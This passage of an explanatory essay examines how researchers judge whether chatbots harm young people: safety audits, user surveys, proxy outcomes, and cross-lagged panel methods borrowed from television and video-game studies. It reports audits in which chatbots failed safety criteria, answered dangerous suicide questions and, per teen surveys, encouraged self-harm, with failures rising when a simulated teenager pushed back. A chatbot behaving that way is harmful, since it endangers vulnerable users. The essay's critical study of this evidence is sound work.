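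*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, used a language model instead of a researcher to play the teenager. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the model held 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. At chosen points the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, for instance accepting a chatbot's refusal in one and pushing back in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, comparing them is a fair test of how the teenager's behaviour affects the chatbot. When the simulated teenager pushed back, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

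Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria. This fell to 24.9% when Mock and colleagues added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety. The instruction reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The study also counted missing a hint or offering help too late as failures, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the chatbot encouraged anything dangerous.

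A simulated teenager may not behave like a real one. Four clinicians checked the realism of ten sample conversations and judged the chosen simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings, but they were adults judging whether a machine sounded like a teenager. Keystroke data suggest that young people's real conversations are a different mix. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which used such data, found that young people sought support for psychological problems relatively seldom, though some may deal with distress through role-play instead.

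The way researchers reach a chatbot also changes the result. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times through the API, the direct connection that software developers use. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, the chatbots gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the website. Mock and colleagues used APIs, so a teenager on an ordinary app might get safer replies than their figures suggest.

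How a study scores replies also matters. Cantor and colleagues counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance. When someone asks for a dangerous fact, a direct reply is worse than an indirect one. But when someone described suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, a reply that gave the number of a crisis line counted as direct, while a flat refusal to discuss self-harm did not. Using the number of direct replies to measure danger would therefore count some of the best replies against the chatbot.

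However well researchers conduct an audit, it measures what a chatbot writes and not what happens to its users. To get from one to the other, they would need two more numbers:

extra attempts = conversations in which a user is at risk × share with a bad reply × added risk from a bad reply

Suppose a million teenagers tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and half get a bad reply. If a bad reply raises the chance of an attempt by a tenth of a percentage point compared with a good one, there will be 500 extra attempts. If it makes no difference, there will be none. The audit result is 50% in both cases. A mediocre reply may also be better than no reply, in which case even a chatbot with poor audit results could prevent attempts.

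People often skip the step of choosing an outcome. Researchers from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to audit Character.AI, Nomi and Replika while posing as teenagers. They found it easy to elicit dangerous material and testified about it to California legislators. In Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan argues that such products can cause serious harm. She offers two cases, neither of which came from the audit. One is a bereaved mother's lawsuit, and the other is a podcast host who experimented with a chatbot and found its replies disturbing. The audit did give regulators a good reason to demand better replies, because a company should stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide even without proof of a death.

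### What users say chatbots did

Users can report both what a chatbot wrote and what they think it did to them. In Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin's survey of US teenagers, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm. Nagata and colleagues report that 13.0% in the same survey said a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It is unclear whether the 14.7% is a share of everyone surveyed or only of chatbot users. Nagata and colleagues describe it as a share of adolescents. But only 60.2% of those surveyed had used such a chatbot, and Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports the figure for encountering any of 13 kinds of harm once as a share of users and once as a share of everyone surveyed. If the self-harm figure refers to everyone, about a quarter of users have had this experience. If it refers to users, about 9% of all teenagers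 have.

Either number is surprisingly high. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, 13-year-olds more often than older teenagers, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. The researchers called this last result counterintuitive, because earlier work had found greater online risks among LGBTQ+ youth. Perhaps boys and younger teenagers use riskier products or provoke harmful replies more often. Some teenagers also give extreme answers to surveys for fun. If five in every hundred had done so here, they would account for about a third of the 14.7%. "Encouraged" could also cover both a villain's line in a role-play and a serious reply to someone in despair. Researchers could settle much of this by asking a sample of those who said yes to share the conversation.

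The reports that Replika stopped a suicide attempt come from a much narrower group. Maples and colleagues emailed adult students on a list of Replika users and paid each participant $20 to take a survey. Thirty of them, or 3%, said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, though nobody had directly asked about this. They are therefore less likely to have been saying what the researchers wanted to hear, but others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. In their abstract, Maples and colleagues make a different and weaker claim, that Replika halted the 30 students' suicidal thoughts.

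Only people who had used Replika for over a month could take part, so the survey missed anyone who tried it in a crisis and soon stopped using it. The survey ran in late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis services when they typed certain words. The 3% figure therefore may not hold for other chatbots, or for Replika today.

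A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the 3% figure as a sign that chatbots may help mainly by relieving loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. The survey can't support this, because it measured loneliness only once and had no comparison group of people who didn't use Replika.

One survey's figure is based on what teenagers remember chatbots writing, and the other's on what adult Replika users believe would have happened to them without the chatbot. People may reliably report what a chatbot wrote but be poor judges of what would have happened without it. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that chatbots encourage self-harm five times as often as they prevent suicide.

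### From thoughts to deaths

Researchers often study suicidal thoughts rather than attempts or deaths because thoughts are more common. McBain and colleagues quote federal figures showing that 20.4% of US high school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% reported an attempt. About ten in every 100,000 Americans of that age die by suicide each year, so someone who predicted a death for every student with suicidal thoughts would be wrong about 2,000 times for every time they were right.

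Asking about suicidal thoughts also misses many people who later die by suicide. In 2019 Catherine McHugh and colleagues pooled dozens of studies and found that only about 41% of people who died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts when a clinician or researcher asked them earlier. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 50 years of research and concluded that no known risk factor, including earlier suicidal thoughts and attempts, predicted later ones much better than chance.

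One reason may be that suicidal thoughts and acts have partly different causes. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Nagata and colleagues apply to chatbots, people begin wanting to die when they feel alone and a burden to others, but act on the wish only if they have also lost some of their fear of death and pain. A companion chatbot might relieve the loneliness while long conversations about self-harm reduced the fear. If so, a survey of suicidal thoughts could show improvement among users whose risk of an attempt was rising.

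In treatment research, self-harm and suicidal thoughts have not always changed together. In 2019, Christopher DeCou and colleagues pooled trials of dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. The therapy reduced self-harm, but they found no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. Researchers who had measured only suicidal thoughts might have abandoned a useful treatment.

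### When a proxy can replace the real outcome

An outcome that predicts death can still be a bad substitute for it. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The drugs did so, but they also killed people in another way. When researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

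In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid proxy. In simplified form, the treatment must change the proxy, the proxy must predict the real outcome, and the treatment must affect the real outcome only through the proxy. The heart drugs met the first two conditions and failed the third. Noise blasts have the same weakness. Even if violent people set louder blasts, a game could change the blasts without changing violence, or change violence without changing the blasts.

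None of the usual chatbot proxies clearly meets the third condition. A chatbot could affect self-harm through loneliness, sleep, a single dangerous reply, or a decision not to call a friend, and a loneliness score measures only the first. Using a chatbot might also change how people answer the questionnaire. A teenager who discusses dark feelings with a chatbot every night may become more willing to admit them to a researcher, and the recorded rate of suicidal thoughts would then rise even if the thoughts had not become more common.

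Researchers can also test a proxy by comparing it with the real outcome across many trials. If products that improved one reliably improved the other, later trials could rely on the proxy alone. Far too few chatbot trials have recorded self-harm to make this comparison.

For now, the best available outcome is self-harm itself, including episodes that are not suicide attempts. Self-harm is far more common than suicide, and people treated for it in hospital are in real danger. In a 2014 review, Robert Carroll and colleagues found that about one in 60 of these patients died by suicide within a year. But most teenagers who harm themselves never go to hospital, so most episodes are missing from hospital records. Researchers can find many of these with a confidential questionnaire, provided that they ask everyone the same questions in the same way and decide what will count before they see the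 answers.

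## Telling cause from reverse cause: what television and game studies learned by following children

A single survey cannot show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first, even if it measures self-harm perfectly. Because a cause must come before its effect, researchers can question the same people again later to see which came first. Television researchers have done this since 1960, and they still disagree about what the results mean.

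### Television and the boys of Columbia County

In 1960 Leonard Eron and colleagues studied 875 eight-year-olds, almost the whole third grade of Columbia County, New York. The children named classmates who started fights or shoved people, and the researchers used these nominations to score each child's aggression. Mothers listed their child's favourite programmes, which raters scored for violence. Ten years later the team traced 427 of the children, including 211 boys.

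Eron, Rowell Huesmann, Monroe Lefkowitz and Leopold Walder published the results in 1972. Among the boys, the correlation between a taste for violent programmes at eight and aggression at about 19 was 0.31. The correlation between aggression at eight and a taste for violent programmes at 19 was only 0.01. The team reasoned that if aggressive boys had simply been choosing violent television, the second correlation should have been larger. They concluded that violent television had probably made some of the boys more aggressive. The girls showed no such pattern.

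In 1980 the statistician David Rogosa showed why comparing two crossed correlations does not reveal the direction of an effect. Each correlation depends on how stable aggression and viewing are, as well as on any effect of one on the other. In Columbia County, boys' aggression at eight correlated at 0.21 with their violent viewing at the same age. Early aggression correlated at 0.38 with later aggression, but early taste in television correlated at only 0.05 with later taste, perhaps because mothers reported the early taste and the young men reported the later one. If neither aggression nor television affected the other, we would expect a correlation of about 0.21 × 0.38 = 0.08 between early viewing and later aggression, and 0.21 × 0.05 = 0.01 between early aggression and later taste. The observed 0.01 between early aggression and later taste is therefore weak evidence against reverse causation,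 since later taste hardly correlated even with early taste.

But unequal stability accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.31. A real effect or a confounder could explain the rest. Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist who spent years criticising this research, also objected that the pattern appeared with only one of the study's three measures of aggression.

### Later television studies

Huesmann, Eron and two colleagues reported a second study in 2003. They had interviewed 557 children in the Chicago area in the late 1970s and traced 329 of them about 15 years later. Childhood viewing of violent television correlated with adult aggression at 0.21 among men and 0.19 among women. Of the men who had watched the most violent television as boys, 42% had pushed, grabbed or shoved their wives in the past year, compared with 22% of the other men. The link persisted when the team controlled for social class,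 intelligence and several aspects of parenting.

In 2002 Jeffrey Johnson and colleagues published a 17-year study of 707 young people in upstate New York. Of those who watched less than an hour of television a day at about age 14, 5.7% later committed an aggressive act such as an assault, compared with 22.5% of those who watched one to three hours and 28.8% of those who watched more. The researchers controlled for earlier aggression, childhood neglect, family income, parents' education, neighbourhood violence and psychiatric disorders.

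The first of these percentages represents only five people out of 88. Parents who keep a 14-year-old below an hour a day are probably unusual in other ways, such as how closely they supervise their children. Chance could explain the gap of about six points between the other two groups. The study also counted all television, including comedies and sport, so it could not show that violence on the screen was responsible. Critics of both studies raised inherited temperament as another possible confounder, since impulsiveness could lead a boy both to like violent programmes at eight and to get into fights at 22.

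Researchers working for the television network NBC concluded instead that violent television had not made the children they studied more aggressive. In the early 1970s they surveyed about 2,400 primary-school children up to six times and 800 teenage boys up to five times, and found few significant effects. Some other researchers thought the same results were consistent with a weak effect. According to *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a 2003 review that Anderson and Huesmann helped to write, most researchers in the field had accepted by the early 1990s that the effect was real and causal.

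### A false effect from a stable trait

Many researchers responded to criticisms like Rogosa's by adopting the cross-lagged panel model, as Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, recounts. The model predicts later aggression from earlier aggression and earlier exposure together:

Y₂ = a + bY₁ + cX₁ + error

Here X is exposure to violent media, Y is aggression, and the small numbers mark the first and second surveys. The cross-lagged coefficient, c, is the expected difference in later aggression between two children who were equally aggressive at the first survey but differed by one unit in exposure. A second equation swaps X and Y to test for reverse causation.

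This seems to solve the problem, because the researcher now compares children who started out equally aggressive. But suppose that exposure and aggression share only a stable trait, such as a liking for thrills, and that neither affects the other. Aggression correlates at 0.6 with itself over time. It correlates at 0.2 with exposure, whether researchers measure the two in the same year or years apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is the crossed correlation, minus the part that passes through earlier aggression, divided by a correction for the overlap between the two predictors:

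c = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.08 / 0.96 = 0.083

The model therefore estimates an effect where none exists. With 1,000 children, the standard error would be about 0.026, so the result would easily be statistically significant. If exposure were as stable as aggression, the reverse coefficient would also be 0.083, and the researcher might conclude that exposure and aggression each increase the other.

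The error arises because a single aggression score measures a child's usual aggression imperfectly. Suppose two boys have the same score this year, but one plays violent games far more than the other. Since heavy players in this example are slightly more aggressive by nature, the heavy player has probably been calmer than usual this year and the other boy more aggressive than usual. Next year both drift back towards their usual levels, so the heavy player appears to have become more aggressive. If a single score captured a boy's usual level perfectly, scores from the two years would correlate at 1 and the false effect would vanish.

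For the boys of Columbia County, the same formula gives a coefficient of 0.24 for television's effect on aggression, well above 0.083, and about zero for the reverse. But if the correlation between early viewing and later aggression had merely stayed at the starting value of 0.21, as we would expect from a stable trait, the coefficient would still have been 0.14. With only 211 boys, chance could explain the difference between 0.14 and 0.24.

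A later test on real data suggests that the problem may be common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* ran the model on randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large follow-up study, all with correlations between 0.2 and 0.7, and found a significant "effect" in 98% of them. Some of these pairs may really have been cause and effect, but a method that almost always gives a positive answer is little help in identifying them. Usami reports that more than 90% of the analyses of two-way effects in one review of medical and psychological journals used this model.

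### Comparing children with their own usual level

The most popular remedy comes from Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. Their random-intercept model divides each score into parts:

score = average for everyone that year + the child's usual difference from that average + this year's departure

The second part, the random intercept, represents each child's usual level. The model then estimates cross-lagged effects only from departures from that level. If a girl usually plays violent games for five hours a week but averages nine one year, the model estimates whether her aggression rises above its usual level the next year. In the thrill-seeking example the departures are pure chance, so the coefficient is zero, as it should be.

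A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person over time. In Usami's example, people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, but a person's risk goes up during a burst of intense exercise.

*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that the model needs at least three surveys. A correlation of 0.6 between aggression scores one year apart would fall to about 0.36 over two years if each year's aggression depended only on the previous year's, but would stay at 0.6 if aggression came from a stable trait. Two surveys give only one such correlation, which isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Yet Usami, Todo and Murayama found that 49% of more than 300 medical papers using models of this type used only two surveys. Rogosa had already mocked the habit in 1988. The first item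 in his list of myths about longitudinal research, reproduced in a Stanford University course handout, is that two observations make a longitudinal study.

### What the random-intercept model can't fix

A random intercept removes only differences between people that stay the same over time. If a boy's parents divorce when he is 12, he may spend more time on violent games and also get into more fights, and both may last for a year or two. In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 people under 960 sets of conditions. Neither variable affected the other in any of them. The model still found effects whenever a changing influence acted on both variables and persisted from one survey to the next.

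Sorjonen and colleagues then reanalysed data on self-esteem and eating problems among 1,856 Dutch teenagers. The random-intercept model linked higher self-esteem to less emotional eating a year later, with a coefficient of −0.12. A simpler method, which subtracted each teenager's own average from their scores, gave a coefficient of 0.00. They also ran the model backwards in time. If self-esteem reduces emotional eating, then among teenagers who end up with the same level of emotional eating, those who began with higher self-esteem should have begun with more emotional eating. In the data, they began with less. This test is useful but not decisive, because a real delayed effect can fail it if self-esteem and eating also move together at the same time for other reasons.

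Social media researchers now face this difficulty. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* highlights a 2025 study by Jason Nagata and colleagues, which applied a random-intercept model to US children first recruited at nine or ten. When children used social media more than they usually did, they had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later (coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09). Depressive symptoms did not predict later use. After Babel is the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt, who argues that social media harms teenagers, and the result supports him over critics who think depression comes first. But children of that age also go through puberty, change schools and are sometimes bullied, any of which could raise both social media use and depression.

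The interval between surveys also matters. A violent game might make someone irritable for an hour, and a chatbot might contribute to a crisis over several weeks, but a yearly survey would mostly miss both effects. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) warn of a related mistake, in which two things affect each other at about the same time but this appears in the model as a delayed effect.

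Some critics think researchers who use the random-intercept model are answering the wrong question. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, describes their argument that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people, which the model excludes. Suppose a boy plays violent games for two hours every day from the age of six. If this slowly makes him more aggressive than other boys, much of the harm will already be part of his usual level of aggression when a study begins at 12, and the random-intercept model will discard it. The general aggression model predicts this kind of slow accumulation. Hamaker answers that researchers should first specify how quickly they expect a cause to work, and consider other study designs.

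*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that controlling for well-measured confounders is often a reasonable alternative to that model. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, found that both the random intercept model and controlling for confounders can give biased results. The choice depends on whether it is more believable that researchers have measured every important confounder or that the ones they missed do not change. Neither assumption is very believable for chatbots and self-harm, because a sudden crisis is hard to measure and likely to change how someone uses a chatbot.

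### What happened when researchers followed players

Some studies of violent games have found that playing them predicts later aggression, some that aggression predicts later play, and some neither. Maria von Salisch and colleagues surveyed 324 German primary-school children twice, a year apart. Children whose classmates and teachers rated them as aggressive developed a stronger preference for violent games over the year, as the reverse-causation account predicts.

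One-way results need care, because researchers often conclude that an effect runs in one direction when only that direction reaches statistical significance. After Babel describes a 2019 study of 597 Canadian pupils that is often cited as evidence that depression leads to social media use. Among girls, depression significantly predicted later use, with a coefficient of 0.131. Among boys, use predicted later depression with a coefficient of 0.145, which just missed significance. The boys' estimate was larger but less precise, so the study could not rule out an effect of social media on boys' depression.

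Sarah Coyne and Laura Stockdale's 2021 study followed about 500 American adolescents for ten years. It used a person-centred method, which groups people with similar histories, unlike the random-intercept model, which compares people with themselves. About 4% played very violent games from the start, 23% played them moderately, and 73% started low and gradually played more. After ten years, the moderate group was the most aggressive. If more violence in games simply produced more aggression, the heaviest early players should have been the most aggressive, but there were only about 20 of them, too few to say much about. The moderate group's aggression could come from years of steady play or from whatever kept them playing. Boys were more likely than girls to be in the moderate and heaviest groups, and the heaviest early players were more often depressed at the outset.

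Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, concluded that violent games make players more aggressive and that the aggression then spreads to their friends, with an effect that lasts for months. In this study, 2,502 American adults described their own gaming and aggression and those of three people close to them, and 980 of them did so again six months later. Participants' own violent gaming did not significantly predict their later aggression (coefficient −0.07), but their friends' violent gaming did (coefficient 0.09).

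The published correlations look very much like the thrill-seeking example. Friends' gaming correlated at 0.18 with participants' aggression in the first survey and at 0.18 with their aggression six months later, and aggression correlated at 0.50 with itself. A stable trait that people share with their friends would give

(0.18 − 0.50 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.18²) = 0.093,

which is almost exactly what Greitemeyer found. People do tend to choose friends who resemble them. The participants also supplied all the information about their friends, so an aggressive person who assumes that everyone else is aggressive could have created part of the link. As for players' own gaming, Greitemeyer blames the missing effect on a crude one-question measure and cites a meta-analysis of other follow-up studies with an average coefficient of 0.11. That is not far above 0.083 either.

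### Which factors to control for

When Greitemeyer also controlled for how aggressive the friends were, the friends' gaming no longer significantly predicted participants' aggression. Greitemeyer took this as a sign that games make the friends aggressive and that their aggression then spreads to participants. A sceptic could say that the friends were already aggressive, and that this explains both their taste in games and their influence on others. The regression would give the same results in either case, so it can't show whether controlling for the friends' aggression hides a real effect that works through it or removes a false one created by confounding.

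The sceptics generally favour more controls. In 2012 Ferguson and colleagues reported a three-year study of 165 young people that controlled for family violence, friends' behaviour, depression and antisocial traits. They found no link between violent games and later aggression. Defenders of the link can reply that violent games might change a player's friends or personality, in which case controlling for these would hide part of the harm. Each side can therefore explain away the other's results in good faith.

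The same problem can arise with chatbots and sleep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 7% of teenagers who sleep badly and 3% of those who sleep well harm themselves within a year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Three quarters of chatbot users sleep badly, compared with a quarter of non-users. The risk is then 6% among users and 4% among non-users. Controlling for sleep makes this difference disappear. That is the right result if the teenagers slept badly before they ever used a chatbot. But if late-night chats ruined their sleep, the chatbots caused the whole difference, and controlling for sleep hides their effect.

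Researchers should usually control for things they measured before exposure began, but not for things that exposure could have changed. A 2019 study by Kira Riehm and colleagues used three surveys of 6,595 US adolescents, taking mental health from the first, social media use from the second and the outcome from the third. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day had 1.6 times the risk of anxiety, depression and similar problems of those who used none. This order makes reverse causation less likely, but a teenager could have become depressed between the first and second surveys and started using social media more as a result.

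Controlling for depression in the second survey would deal with that, but would also remove from the estimate any harm social media had already done by then. When people use social media year after year, the same depression can be both a result of last year's use and a reason for this year's. James Robins, whose work on target trials came up earlier, developed methods for this situation. One gives extra weight to people whose exposure was unusual for someone with their history, so that past depression no longer predicts who is exposed. It works only for factors researchers have measured, and they would need to measure depression often.

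### A checklist for follow-up studies

1. How many times did researchers question people? With only two surveys, they can't separate stable differences from change.
2. When did exposure begin? If most participants had already used the product for years, the study may have missed early harm or counted it as part of their usual level.
3. Does the interval fit the suspected process? Annual surveys are a poor way to study a crisis that develops in two weeks.
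4. Did the researchers measure exposure and the outcome in the same way each time, and from the same informant?
5. How many people dropped out, and were they worse off at the start than those who stayed?
6. Does the coefficient compare people with one another or with their own usual level? A study that reports both is more useful, particularly if they disagree.
7. Do the correlations fade as the gap between surveys grows? If they hardly fade, suspect a stable trait, and work out what coefficient it would produce by itself.
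8. What could have changed in people's lives between surveys and affected both exposure and outcome? Bereavement, bullying, a new school and a new medication are all worth checking.
9. When did the researchers measure each control variable? Be wary of any that the product could have altered, and of missing ones that came first.
10. How precise are the estimates in each direction? "Not significant" may mean only that the study was too small.
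11. How many people actually had the outcome? A dramatic percentage may represent five of them.
12. Did the researchers choose their model and controls before seeing the data, and does the result survive other reasonable choices?

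## What follow-up studies of chatbot users have found

In 2026 a team led by Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, published two papers on AI use and depression that seem to contradict each other. In January the team linked daily AI use to more depression. In May, after following people over time, it reported no significant difference between frequent users and everyone else.

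### One team, two answers

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 20,847 people conducted in April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Of the 10.3% who used AI every day, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the others. Daily users had 29% higher odds of such a score (95% interval 15% to 46%) after the team controlled for age, gender, education, income, race and type of neighbourhood.

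Odds make a difference look larger when the outcome is common. Going by the raw percentages, daily users were about 24% more likely to be at least moderately depressed. Their average score was 7.4, against 6.3 for the rest, which gives a d of about 0.16 and an r of about 0.05. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, Christopher Ferguson, the critic of research on violent games, called the correlations too trivial to worry about. One point out of 27 is small, but if AI made daily users 24% more likely to be depressed, that would matter a great deal. Ferguson's stronger objection is that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could create a correlation by itself.

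More frequent use was not clearly linked to more depression. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. When the team separated types of use, personal use was linked to depression, but use for work or school was not. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for people, or people who feel low may be more inclined to confide in one. The odds were highest among people aged 45 to 64, although the paper's summary mentions younger users in particular. There was no significant link among those aged 18 to 24, but only 214 people in that group used AI daily, so the study could easily have missed a link. It included nobody under 18.

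The survey did not measure participants' earlier mental health. Perlis and colleagues accept that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression.

In the May paper, Perlis and colleagues applied the target trial method to surveys from June 2024 to January 2025. They compared changes in depression scores between people who used AI several times a week or more and everyone else. At follow-up, the frequent users' scores were 0.18 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse.

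The two papers can both be right. Suppose that frequent users average 7.4 points and other people 6.3, both in June and in December. A survey in either month would show a gap of 1.1 points, but a study of change would show no difference between the groups, because neither average moved. We would expect this if people who were already more depressed took up AI, or if something like loneliness or insomnia led to both depression and frequent AI use. The team favours this kind of explanation, suggesting in a passage quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* that the earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding".

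However, the gap would also stay constant if AI had made its users more depressed before June and then done no further harm. The study classified people by how often they used AI at the first survey, not by when they had started. Any earlier harm was therefore part of their starting point, as it was in the hormone studies that missed an early risk to the heart.

The papers also defined heavy use differently. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who used AI at least several times a week did not use it daily, so the May definition includes many lighter users. Chance probably contributed too, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the May interval excludes both 0.86 and 1.08.

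### What an average depression score can miss

The May result is reasonable evidence that using AI does not make most adults much more depressed within a few months. It is poor evidence about companion chatbots, because the study counted any use of AI, including writing code and drafting emails. Suppose one in ten frequent users confided in a chatbot and this raised their depression scores by five points, enough to move from mild to moderate depression. The average among frequent users would rise by half a point, which is within the study's margin of error.

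Severe harm to a few people would be even harder to detect. If 2% of frequent users became ten points worse, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.2 points. The team used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to look for groups that responded differently, and found no significant sign of any (p = 0.81). But only 3,109 people returned for the follow-up. If frequent users returned at the same rate as others, about 466 of those people were frequent users, and 2% of 466 is about nine. A test is unlikely to detect a group that small, especially if nobody measured what its members had in common.

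Self-harm is rarer still. If one adult in 200 attempted suicide each year, 466 people would make about one attempt in six months, and a chatbot that doubled the risk would add about one more. Answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question, on thoughts of death and self-harm, might have been more informative, but the January paper reports only total scores, and the May paper's main outcome was also the total score.

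### Does loneliness come before or after?

Folk and Dunn (2026) studied companionship more directly in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so.

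The results depended on how loneliness was measured. When people answered a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, those who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and heavier chatbot use also predicted feeling more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any later loss of connection.

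Both measures supported the finding that loneliness precedes chatbot use, but the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier rests on one question. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, attributes this difference to how stable the two kinds of loneliness are. This is plausible because a feeling of isolation can come and go, while a person's friends and family seldom change much in four months, so a broad measure of connection leaves little change for chatbot use to predict.

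The result could instead come from imprecise measurement or chance. A single question gives only a rough measure of how isolated someone was at the start, and imprecise starting scores can create false effects, as in the example of the thrill-seeking children. Using two measures also gives researchers two chances of a positive result. Folk and Dunn describe the analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A study that named its measure in advance and asked several questions about isolation could show which explanation is right.

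In *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation and on chatbot use were small and about equal. He didn't want to call the pattern a "spiral", because other things in people's lives might be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The surveys did ask about some of these, including moving house, a breakup, a new relationship and becoming a parent. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people did not use chatbots more after such events. Those events are therefore unlikely confounders, but this finding doesn't rule out a depression that comes on slowly, which could easily raise both loneliness and chatbot use.

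*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found, over three surveys, that students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely. But they were also more anxious about social contact, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The random-intercept model did not produce stable estimates, so the researchers used a version of the ordinary cross-lagged model. Lasting differences between students could therefore account for either link to loneliness.

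### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a product designed for companionship, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone had used Character.AI for at least a month before the study, and half had for more than a year.

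The team measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed to them. It measured well-being with six questions on matters such as mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The paper concludes that people who stay engaged with AI companions have lower well-being, mainly because they spend less time with other people. For intensity of use, the argument has three steps:

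1. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the first survey also did so a year later (coefficient 0.43).
2. People who used them more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, according to the same survey (−0.17).
3. People who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being, again according to the same survey (about 0.14).

Multiplying the last two coefficients gives −0.024, the estimated link between chatbot use and well-being through human contact. Only the first step connects an earlier answer with a later one, and it shows that heavy users often remain heavy users, which is not disputed. The other two steps connect answers people gave on the same day.

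Because the model takes account of earlier engagement and well-being, it shows that people who had become more engaged than expected also tended to have lower well-being than expected. It can't show which changed first. Suppose a man loses his job eight months into the study, stops seeing his former colleagues and starts talking to a chatbot every night. At the second survey he will report heavy use, little human contact and low well-being. A man whose chatbot habit led him to neglect his friends will report the same things. The study measured time with other people only at the second survey, so it can't show that anyone's human contact had fallen.

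Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The coefficient for intensity of use was −0.03 (p = 0.51), and those for companionship and disclosure were similar. This doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because the model held later engagement fixed. If chatbots do harm for as long as people keep using them, holding later engagement fixed would hide much of the harm, just as controlling for sleep could hide an effect of late-night chats.

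A fairer estimate adds the direct coefficient to the indirect one through later engagement, which was also −0.03. The sum, −0.06, is roughly what an ordinary cross-lagged model would give. People whose use was one standard deviation heavier at the start ended up about a sixteenth of a standard deviation lower in well-being. In the thrill-seeking example, a stable trait alone produced a coefficient of 0.083, and with only two surveys, Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that a stable trait produced their result too.

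The same Stanford group had already published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that heavy use was associated with low well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, particularly those who mainly wanted companionship. People who disclosed more to the chatbots also had lower well-being. A single survey can't show that chatbots worsen loneliness, as the headline suggests, because people with few confidants and a lot on their minds already have good reason to confide in a chatbot. The two samples may also overlap, so the later study is not necessarily independent support for the earlier one.

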